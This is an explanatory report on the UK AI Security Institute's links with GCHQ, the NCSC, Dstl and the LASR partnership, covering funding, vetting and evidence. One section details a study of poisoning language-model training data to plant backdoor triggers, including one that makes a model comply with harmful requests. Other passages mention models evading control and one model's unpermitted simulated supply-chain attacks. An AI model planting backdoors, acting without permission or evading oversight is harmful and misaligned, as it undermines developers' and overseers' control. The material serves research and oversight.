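# The UK AI Security Institute's working ties with GCHQ, the NCSC and defence science bodies

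## The institute and its security partners

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the UK government. It tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to find out what harm those models could do or help people do. The institute is civilian and publishes much of its work, but since 2023 it has also worked with far more secretive parts of the state: Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the signals intelligence and cyber agency; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of GCHQ; and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership formed in 2024, also links AISI to these bodies.

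AISI works with GCHQ and Dstl because together they should be able to design better tests. AISI has early access to new models and employs people who know how to test them, while GCHQ and Dstl know things about hostile states and weapons programmes that outside researchers cannot learn. The ties also raise the question of whether the partners' concerns now determine what a civilian institute studies.

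### A research institute without legal powers

The government launched AISI at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, building on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to its *About* page, staff test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and look for remedies, partly through more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Their subjects include how much a model can assist a cyber-attack, how well its safeguards (such as trained refusals and filters) hold up, and whether it could evade attempts to control it.

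AISI began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) records the government's July 2026 announcement of AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. At the end of November, the footer of AISI's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed the institute in DSIT.

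Kanishka Narayan is the minister who speaks for AISI. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, addresses Narayan as Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, attending Cabinet.

AISI is small compared with its partners. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that £240 million of DSIT's settlement would go to the institute, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced a further £120 million.

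The institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of developers, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. So far the large developers have mostly agreed to give access. DSIT (2026) states in its annual report and accounts for 2025 to 2026 that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

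A company's consent matters most for models it has not yet released or runs only on its own servers. AISI can test open-weight models without asking, because anyone can download them. In a February 2025 letter, the responsible minister told the institute to test models from every source, open or closed (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*).

AISI also cannot stop a model's release. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI judged a serious risk of helping users to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), replying in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and existing legislation on dangerous chemical and biological incidents. Narayan named no power to hold back a model, and described AISI as working with AI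 companies to understand their systems and to develop and test remedies.

Whether this should change is disputed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it complains that AISI has first-rate technical skill but no connection to anyone who can act on its findings. Narayan defended the voluntary system that summer but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

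Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, which probably affects its security ties too. A developer that lets a research institute test an unreleased model might be less happy for an intelligence agency to study the results, and could respond by sharing less. AISI therefore has a reason to keep some distance from its intelligence partners, or at least to be careful about what it passes on to them.

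### GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl

GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary and has two functions under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. One is to gather intelligence from communications and other electronic signals, including by interfering with the equipment that produces them. The other is to advise the government and others on cryptography and on protecting information. GCHQ may use its intelligence-gathering powers only for national security, to prevent or detect serious crime, or to protect the country's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people overseas.

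GCHQ needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to use its more intrusive methods. Ordinarily, a Secretary of State decides that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must then approve that decision. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, leads the judicial commissioners and inspects how the agencies use their powers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both Houses, examines the agencies' spending, policy and administration and, within limits, their operations. It can take secret evidence, and the Prime Minister can keep sensitive passages out of its published reports.

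Ordinary select committees scrutinise AISI in Parliament, and they have no routine access to intelligence. In September 2026, the science committee wrote to Narayan asking for an update on AI safety. The parliamentarians who follow AISI most closely are therefore not the ones who can see the secret parts of a joint project between AISI and GCHQ.

GCHQ employs several thousand people. The Single Intelligence Account funds it, along with the Security Service (MI5) and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). The governance statement in *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) covers the three agencies together. A combined account does not show how much GCHQ spends on AI or on work with AISI.

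The NCSC began work in 2016 and carries out much of GCHQ's protective function. As the UK's national technical authority for cyber security, it warns of threats, publishes guidance and helps organisations that have suffered serious attacks. It operates under the same statute and minister as GCHQ. Much of its output is public so that people can use its advice. A tie between AISI and the NCSC is therefore a tie with GCHQ, though with its most open part. It does not by itself show that AISI works with the people who collect intelligence.

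Dstl is the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It employs several thousand people and answers through the ministry to the Defence Secretary. It is not an intelligence agency, and the 1994 Act does not govern it. The government created Dstl in July 2001 by splitting up an older research agency. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (Dstl, 2025), it was a trading fund, a public body that lives on what it charges its customers, until April 2017. Since then it has been an executive agency within the defence vote, the money that Parliament grants for defence. Dstl is valuable to AISI because it works on subjects that few civilian laboratories can study. At its headquarters in Porton Down, Wiltshire, British government scientists have studied chemical weapons since the First World War and biological weapons since the Second, and they now do so for defensive purposes.

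### Who may know what

The British government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. The department responsible for a post decides which level of vetting it needs. The details of access and checks below come from the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, updated in September 2024. The residence figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page.

| Level | Access | Main checks | UK residence usually needed |
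|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | OFFICIAL; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision and with written authorisation | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No figure given |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Public figures at risk, certain sensitive sites, information of value to terrorists | The baseline, plus a security questionnaire, employer's records, all convictions and MI5 records | 2 years or more |
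| Security Check (SC) | Regular, unsupervised access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit and financial history | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | As for SC, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | 10 years or more |

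The baseline standard applies to every civil servant and is not formally a clearance. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is meant to keep terrorists away from people, places and useful information, and is not a step towards access to secret papers. Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV) are the levels that matter for intelligence.

The years of residence are AISI's guide for its own applicants, and other employers may ask for longer. The general guidance gives no number of years for any of these levels. Residence matters because vetting depends on records, and someone who arrived last year has few British records to check. DV also involves interviews, which the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes require detailed disclosure of personal history, including relationships and drug use.

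Codeword material is classified information that its owners restrict further, to a list of people who need it for a particular purpose. Intelligence from intercepted communications is often handled this way. Access to codeword material at the TOP SECRET level requires DV clearance and, as with any classified paper, a reason to see it.

Suppose AISI asks a biologist whether a model's fluent laboratory instructions would help someone build a biological weapon. A good university scientist can say whether the instructions are correct, but whether they would help depends on what has stopped people in the past. If weapons programmes have repeatedly failed at one particular step, an answer that solves that step is dangerous even if the rest of it is poor, while an answer that explains every other step may add almost nothing.

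A biologist with only the baseline check has to work out where past efforts went wrong from published history, which is patchy. With SC, the same person could read a SECRET assessment of those failures and write test questions around them. If the assessment rests on intercepted messages under a TOP SECRET codeword, either the biologist needs DV or a colleague who has it must turn the intelligence into an instruction that reveals none of it, such as "test this step more thoroughly". This helps, but without the reason, the biologist cannot tell whether the step matters because a hostile state is stuck on it or because an analyst had a hunch, and so cannot judge borderline answers very well.

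Even the instruction alone may be secret, because a list of the steps that the government tests reveals which ones it thinks are hard. The finished evaluation can then become classified too. If it does, AISI cannot publish it, and can show it in full to the company whose model it tested only if someone there holds a suitable clearance. Access to secrets can improve a test, but it can also reduce the number of people who can learn from the test or check it.

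### What the public record can show

Nearly everything public about the ties comes from four kinds of source, and each has its own blind spot.

Press releases establish dates and name partners, but they often describe work that has barely begun. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly with AISI and the NCSC, states that work is "underway" with both on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The passage gives no staff numbers, budget or deadline.

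Job advertisements are in some ways better evidence. An employer has little reason to require a clearance that the post does not need, because doing so rules out good candidates. But an advertisement does not show who got the job or which papers that person went on to read. Joint publications prove that two organisations agreed on a text, but they seldom reveal who contributed what, and they do not disclose any classified material behind them.

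Parliamentary answers carry weight because ministers must not knowingly mislead Parliament, but ministers may decline to answer. When asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Narayan (2026) gave the same refusal in March when asked about xAI's model Grok. In another answer that day, Narayan (2026) stated in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute "works with the national security community", which could mean anything from occasional contact to close collaboration.

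AISI's correspondence with GCHQ is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act does not apply to GCHQ, and it gives an absolute exemption to information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, even when another department holds it.

The evidence for any one tie varies in strength. A document that both bodies signed, or a named official in a named post, proves a working link. If a minister has announced a partnership but no results have been published, there is so far evidence only of the announcement. What a cleared AISI scientist learnt from GCHQ, and whether it altered a test, must almost always be inferred. Officials can publicise cyber advice far more easily than work on weapons or intelligence, so counting public mentions would probably overstate the NCSC's importance to AISI and understate that of Dstl and the rest of GCHQ.

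## First links with the intelligence community, 2023–2024

The first documented link between AISI and GCHQ predates AISI. In April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, initially called the Foundation Model Taskforce and based in DSIT. Ian Hogarth, who became its chair in June, reported to both of them. On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government told Parliament that month that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security".

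### Three security officials on the advisory board

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven initial members of its external advisory board. Three were senior security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges; and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's joint representative for the coming AI Safety Summit, who became vice-chair. Hogarth explained the mix by saying that several risks from frontier AI touch on national security.

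Nobody on the list came from Dstl, although Collins's job covered defence. GCHQ's most senior official sat on the board, so GCHQ had the clearest early tie to the Taskforce of the security bodies in this history.

A seat on the board shows that leaders were in contact, but not that their staff worked together. The board could advise the Taskforce but did not run it. DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for the team, and the department's top civil servant accounted for its money. None of the progress reports describes a board meeting or any advice the board gave. The head of an intelligence agency is unlikely to help write test questions. Keast-Butler and Collins could more plausibly have told their staff to cooperate or agreed to release information the Taskforce needed, but there is no public record that they did either.

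The board carried over to the new institute when the Taskforce became AISI on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) still listed Keast-Butler and Collins as members. Van Someren was not listed, but the list was explicitly incomplete.

### Hiring researchers, with no promise of cleared staff

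In the progress reports of September 2023, October 2023 and February 2024, Hogarth tracked the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The reports do not include a promise to recruit people with security clearance or a count of those who had it. In June 2023, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. The total reached 50 years by September and 150 by late October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second report. The third report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), gives a total of 168 years for January 2024. By then AISI had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

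The recruits came from companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft, from universities and from AI safety non-profits. The first report announced two secondments, both from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways to govern new technology. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office. Its head of safety, Nate Burnikell, had worked on Covid, supply chains and help for Ukrainian refugees, and his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists no intelligence post.

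Some of these people probably held clearances anyway, and it would be surprising if a senior Downing Street official had none. But very few of the institute's scientists could probably have seen TOP SECRET material, because Hogarth assembled the team in a few months by hiring from across the world, and recent arrivals in the UK cannot usually get Developed Vetting.

The Taskforce turned to outside specialists for security subjects. These included Trail of Bits, an American cyber security firm that worked on cyber-attacks, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and the research organisation RAND. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October, and AISI had more than 20 by February. The progress reports do not list GCHQ, the NCSC or Dstl among the partners.

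### The intelligence assessment of October 2023

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) announced the new institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and said the government was taking the "highly unusual step" of publishing an assessment by the intelligence community. He argued that the government should test models itself because companies should not mark their own homework and only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

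The assessment was one part of a three-part publication. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists the other two as a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and a set of future scenarios from the Government Office for Science. Hogarth later wrote that the material included previously classified information.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* combined intelligence with published research and expert opinion, and left out military uses of AI. Its analysts expected digital threats, such as cyber-attacks and fraud, to be the most likely and most damaging up to 2025. They thought generative AI was unlikely (a 25 to 35% chance on their scale) to fully automate hacking by then. They expected political risks, such as disinformation, to become as significant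 as digital ones by 2025.

The analysts judged that a model could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks. The groups would still need components, equipment and practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Those barriers had been falling, and generative AI could make them fall faster. The assessment names these general obstacles but not the specific steps at which real programmes have failed.

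The analysts also wrote that governments were "highly likely" to lack full insight into what AI companies were doing. AISI had early access to models and could supply some of that insight, so GCHQ also had something to gain from the relationship.

It is hard to tell how much the assessment influenced AISI's own plans. In its February 2024 approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) traced its agenda to three risk areas in the discussion paper: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. It then credited discussions with industry and academia for setting the scope and priorities, and did not mention the security agencies at that point. AISI probably did not copy its agenda from the intelligence assessment, because the two had different priorities. The intelligence analysts did not include loss of control among the most significant risks up to 2025, but AISI made it a priority.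 The analysts also gave disinformation great weight, while AISI's February plan had no separate team or workstream for it.

### The founding paper and unpublished results

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, presented to Parliament in November 2023, set out AISI's purpose. Under its heading for national security partners, a single sentence says that AISI would draw on the "specialist expertise of the defence and national security community" to assess national security risks. The sentence names no agency and sets no terms for staff, clearances or shared information. The paper is more specific about civilian partners. For societal impacts alone, it names the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several research programmes.

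The paper's case for a state institute depends partly on secret knowledge. DSIT argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because such tests "require access to very sensitive knowledge". That argument holds for tests that use such knowledge, but not for a cyber test that a private contractor builds from public sources, although a government may still be more independent of the developer than the contractor is. For the argument to apply to AISI's own tests, AISI would have to obtain secret knowledge from bodies such as GCHQ and Dstl and use it in them.

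The paper promised that AISI would "make its work available to the world", and Sunak had said much the same in October. The detailed commitments were weaker. AISI would share findings "appropriately" and pass results to other countries where it could do so safely and securely. DSIT did not list what the institute would hold back.

In February 2024, AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, because people who knew them could manipulate the results. A developer that had seen the questions, for example, could train a model to do well on them or to perform below its ability. AISI would publish only a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It did not say who would decide what fell into these categories, or whether a security partner could veto publication. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AISI left out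 a result to protect a company's secrets, to protect the state's, or because it had nothing worth publishing.

### The NCSC guidelines of November 2023

On 27 November, less than four weeks after AISI's launch, the NCSC published guidelines on how to build AI systems that resist attack. The guidelines help gauge how closely the two bodies were working together, because both were concerned with AI security and presented their work as a follow-up to Bletchley.

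AISI had no documented part in the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines list the American cyber agency CISA and 21 other international bodies as fellow publishers, and thank 17 outside contributors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. Neither AISI nor the Taskforce appears on either list or in the further reading. The NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, quotes the Technology Secretary but does not mention AISI. Nor does *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a blog post by an NCSC policy official, Claire W, which links the guidelines to the summit.

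The list of contributors omits AISI, but it also omits DSIT and every other British department, so the NCSC may simply not have credited colleagues in government. Work on the guidelines had presumably also begun well before AISI existed. But the text does suggest that the two bodies divided the work. The NCSC told developers to test the security of their systems before release, and placed tests of safety and fairness outside the scope of its guidelines. AISI was setting up to do many of those other tests. Their remits still overlapped, because AISI's founding paper covered AI security as well as AI safety, including the protection of models from theft and tampering.

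### The first research priorities

In the founding paper, DSIT expected AISI's early evaluations to cover four areas: dual-use capabilities (those that can serve harmful as well as useful ends), societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. By February 2024 AISI had turned these into a working list, which the table shows alongside the early work AISI described in its approach to evaluations, most of it from before the summit.

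| Priority in February 2024 | What AISI planned to test | Early work it described | Named partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyber | Whether models make attacks easier | Comparison of models with experts on the separate stages of an attack | Trail of Bits |
| Misuse: chemistry and biology | Whether models make serious harm easier | 101 microbiology questions put to successive models | None; AISI's own team |
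| Societal impacts | Effects on individuals and society, and what people use AI for | Tests for bias in images and career advice | None |
| Autonomous systems | Whether models can copy themselves, persuade or deceive people, or build better models | Demonstrations of phishing, deception and weak oversight | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research |
| Safeguards | How well protections withstand attempts to get round them | Attempts to break the safeguards of existing models | Faculty AI |

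The cyber work found a limited number of tasks on which 2023 models might help a novice. It relied on expert judgement and had no comparison group of people working without a model. In the microbiology test, accuracy rose from about 5% for 2021 models to 60% for 2023 models. This score measures what a model knows, but not whether it would help someone build a weapon. Dstl or GCHQ might have been able to judge that, but AISI's published account doesn't indicate that anyone asked them.

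GCHQ and the NCSC may still have helped. The founding paper said that tests of dual-use capabilities would draw heavily on expertise "inside and outside of government", and this is the kind of help AISI would have been least free to describe. AISI was also building up its own cyber team. A job notice that WiredGov carried in January 2024 sought someone to lead tests of cyber misuse using threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) and cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attack and defence). GCHQ and the NCSC know a great deal about both methods.

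AISI's definition of misuse narrowed over the winter. In November DSIT had included persuasion and large-scale disinformation alongside cyber, chemistry and biology. In February AISI limited its misuse work to cyber and to chemistry and biology, on the grounds that these could cause large-scale harm, and kept persuasion under autonomous systems. The narrower list fits the interests of both the security agencies and the AI safety researchers whom the institute was hiring, so it is poor evidence of pressure from either group.

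The list included social harms. AISI appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead this work, and gave its study of bias as much prominence as its study of misuse. In one experiment, the researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. The model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents. It did so only 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent, and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

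In May 2024, AISI published its first test results as an institute. They covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. Summerfield had been appointed only three months earlier, and studies of how AI affects people take time, so the omission may not mean that the institute had lost interest in them.

AISI said it chose risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner that did. A partner can therefore change AISI's agenda without giving it instructions. If Dstl offers chemists, or GCHQ offers people who understand real cyber-attacks, AISI can take on work that was previously impractical, and may move staff and money towards it. In 2023 and early 2024, the partners AISI named as supplying such skills were companies and non-profits.

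## The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) appears to be the first publicly announced project to name AISI, GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl together as partners. It is a partnership rather than a single laboratory, and the government uses it to fund AI security research at several universities and at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Plexal, an innovation company, connects the researchers with businesses.

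### Launch and funding

Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, announced LASR on 25 November 2024 at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference in London. His speech, *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, dealt mostly with Russian cyber-attacks on Ukraine and NATO members, but he also warned that hostile states were beginning to use AI. North Korea, for example, had tried to use it to write malware faster and look for security gaps. LASR would bring experts together to "assess the impact of AI on our national security".

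McFadden told the conference that the new laboratory would be "at the University of Oxford". The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* described a more modest role, in which the university shared the lead with the Turing and the government. In its news item about the launch, LASR (2024) quotes McFadden's sentence but omits the reference to Oxford.

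Work began the following month. A parliamentarian asked whether LASR would be running in time to inform the Strategic Defence Review, the government's reassessment of defence policy. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 11 December that the programme had "only just started its work" (Doughty 2024, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*).

The government's first contribution was £8.22 million, about an eighth of what AISI now receives in a year. It came from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across departments. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* describes the funding model as "catalytic", meaning public money starts the research and is meant to attract industry money to continue it.

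In May 2025 the government committed another £7 million for the next financial year, as McFadden (2025) announced in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*. That brought the announced public funding to just over £15 million. McFadden also announced a partnership with Cisco, the American networking company, which would work with GCHQ and the NCSC, run challenges for researchers and companies across the UK, and build a demonstrator in the North West of England. Cisco was LASR's first technology partner, but McFadden did not say how much it would pay, so it is hard to judge whether the catalytic model has worked.

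### Which partners do the work

The launch announcement listed ten partners. Markson (2024) reported in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* that they included AISI and Dstl. Oxford's list has eight partners and omits those two. The descriptions in the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* and LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* also omit them.

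| Account | AISI | Dstl | GCHQ and the NCSC | Other government partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, reported by Markson | Named | Named | Both named | Foreign Office, DSIT |
| University of Oxford | Not named | Not named | Both named | Foreign Office, DSIT |
| The Alan Turing Institute | Not named | Not named | "Intelligence agencies" | Foreign Office, DSIT |
| LASR | Not named | Not named | Not named | "HM Government" |

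All four accounts name Oxford, the Turing, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, the delivery partners that carry out the programme. Plexal's *LASR work commences* explains what each does. Oxford trains doctoral students and studies risks in AI supply chains (the models, data and software that a company takes from others to build its own system). The Turing looks for vulnerabilities in models and for ways to detect interference with them. Belfast's Centre for Secure Information Technologies combines AI with cyber security, and its research at launch included making AI-based malware detectors harder to fool. Plexal finds companies to work with and helps turn research into products.

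LASR's funding seems to have followed the same pattern. By May 2025 it had funded ten doctoral students at Oxford, a team of nine researchers at the Turing, and research at eight other universities, including Belfast and Lancaster. McFadden did not mention AISI or Dstl when giving these figures.

The later lists may omit AISI because it was then part of DSIT, which Oxford and the Turing both name. That explanation doesn't work for Dstl, because neither list names its parent department, the Ministry of Defence. Dstl may have had a smaller role than the launch announcement implied, or it may have preferred less publicity.

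In a parliamentary answer in January 2025, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, referred to "AISI's collaboration with" LASR and the NCSC. The collaboration aimed to understand how cyber security and AI security affect each other, "coordinating where there are shared objectives" (Vallance, 2025, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*). This wording suggests that AISI and LASR keep each other informed, rather than that AISI runs part of the laboratory. AISI promised again in February 2025 to work with LASR. GCHQ and the NCSC were probably closer to the programme, since Oxford named them and the government chose them to work with Cisco.

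It is unclear who is in charge of LASR. Within six weeks of the launch, ministers from the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office and DSIT had all spoken on its behalf. LASR describes its structure as a "triple helix" of universities, industry and government, and says that each joint project has defined objectives and agreed safeguards. It does not explain who chooses the research or which department makes the final decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much influence AISI has over LASR's priorities, if any.

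### Do LASR and AISI cover the same ground?

The day after the launch, the trade news site Telecoms.com complained in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), without going into detail, that AISI "seems to cover a lot of the same ground as LASR". People use "AI security" for two different problems, and whether the complaint is fair depends on which one is meant.

One problem is the security of AI systems themselves. An attacker might steal a model, tamper with its training data, or trick a company's AI assistant into handing over customer records. The other problem is harm that people do with AI, such as a criminal using a model to write malware. In that case nobody has attacked the model, and it may be working as its developer intended.

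LASR defines AI security as defending models, applications and the systems connected to them against adversaries, according to Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security*. The three research areas on LASR's home page fit this definition: supply chains, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and the computers and networks on which AI runs. But LASR's mission also includes risks "from AI", and McFadden's North Korean example was about a state using AI to attack others.

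AISI's early tests of cyber, chemical and biological misuse were about harm done with AI. Its work on safeguards also involves attacks on AI, because someone who gets round a model's refusals attacks the model in order to do harm with it. The Turing planned to use its LASR funding partly to study safeguards against malicious use, so the two programmes overlap on this subject.

Much of AISI's work lies outside LASR's stated research areas, which do not include chemical and biological weapons, the effects of AI on society, or loss of control. In loss of control, the danger comes from the AI system's own behaviour and does not require a human attacker. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was studying whether models could evade human control and whether they tended to act against their developers' aims. AISI also supports outside research on these questions through the Alignment Project,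 a group of funders that is distributing up to £27 million, more than all the public money announced for LASR by May 2025.

LASR and AISI may be studying different things even when they use the same term. A LASR call for proposals on supply chains, open from March to July 2026, concerned hidden risks in ready-made models that companies build into their own systems. In September 2026, AISI also reported on supply-chain attacks, but the attacker in its simulations was an AI model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out these simulated attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

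The complaint was partly right, because both programmes study attacks on models and AI-assisted hacking, and the government has not published a division of labour between them. But AISI can test models before release, while LASR trains researchers and helps companies develop security products.

### Programmes for companies and a study of poisoned data

Most of the work LASR has publicised supports companies. Its first programme, LASR Validate, invited small and medium-sized firms to apply by February 2025 to test and strengthen their AI security products. Cisco backed a second call that summer, which included work on protecting the data that AI systems use (Cisco, 2025). Plexal also runs an online community and a shared workspace in Stratford, east London, which people in the field can apply to use.

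LASR's research is harder to trace. Its home page has a heading for research findings but lists no papers under it. Its researchers may still have published papers, since academics usually publish under their university's name and may credit a funder only in the acknowledgements, if at all.

A large study of data poisoning that researchers from AISI, the Turing and Anthropic published in October 2025 shows the difficulty. Its subject fits LASR's definition of AI security exactly. Data poisoning means planting harmful material in the data a model learns from. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

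*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could poison a model of any size with a fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, the attack should become harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more data.

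The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by how unpredictable the model's words became when they added the trigger.

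The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. One earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, which at this scale would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

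The researchers found similar results in other settings. They resumed training an existing open model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

They also poisoned the data used in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In this experiment, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

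These results are good evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not have to rise with the size of the training set, but weaker evidence about the danger to the models people use. The largest model in the study was small compared with frontier models, and the backdoors planted in early training produced only gibberish or a change of language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors would survive the safety training developers carry out before release. More complicated behaviours might also need more poisoned documents.

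The study is strong evidence of a working tie between AISI and the Turing. Ed Chapman of the Turing and Xander Davies of AISI designed and ran the experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Javier Rando of Anthropic, advised by two colleagues there, ran the main experiments on models trained from scratch, and Alexandra Souly of AISI ran most of the others.

No public source confirms that LASR supported the study. Its acknowledgements thank "His Majesty's Government" for support without naming LASR, GCHQ or the NCSC. Anthropic credits its own Alignment Science team, AISI's Safeguards team and the Turing. LASR was funding nine Turing researchers by May 2025, and some of the Turing's authors could have been among them, but neither the acknowledgements nor Anthropic's account identifies who funded those authors. The study shows that AISI, like LASR, works on the security of AI systems, but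 this evidence is not enough to count it as a LASR output.

### The Turing's Offensive Security Unit and its turn to defence

LASR comes closest to secret work at the Alan Turing Institute. In June 2026 the institute advertised for researchers to join its Offensive Security Unit, which it described as part of LASR. The unit studies how AI could change cyber-attacks so that the government can prepare for new methods before criminals or hostile states use them. Its staff run controlled experiments and produce reports, demonstrations and briefings for government partners.

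Applicants had to be eligible for DV, the clearance for TOP SECRET material. According to the advertisement, unnamed "defence and security partners" in government would also carry out a check before appointment. Under restrictions set by the Turing's partners, an applicant's place of birth, past nationalities or foreign connections could rule them out. The posts paid between £45,505 and £51,465 and lasted two years. In a second advertisement, for an engineer, the Turing wrote that the unit "will be" a dedicated team, which suggests that it was still being set up.

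These requirements are better evidence of secret work than LASR's partner lists, though they do not show what intelligence the staff will see. The Turing's director for defence and national security science leads the unit, in close collaboration with government partners that the advertisements do not name. GCHQ is an obvious candidate, given its place in LASR, but this is an inference.

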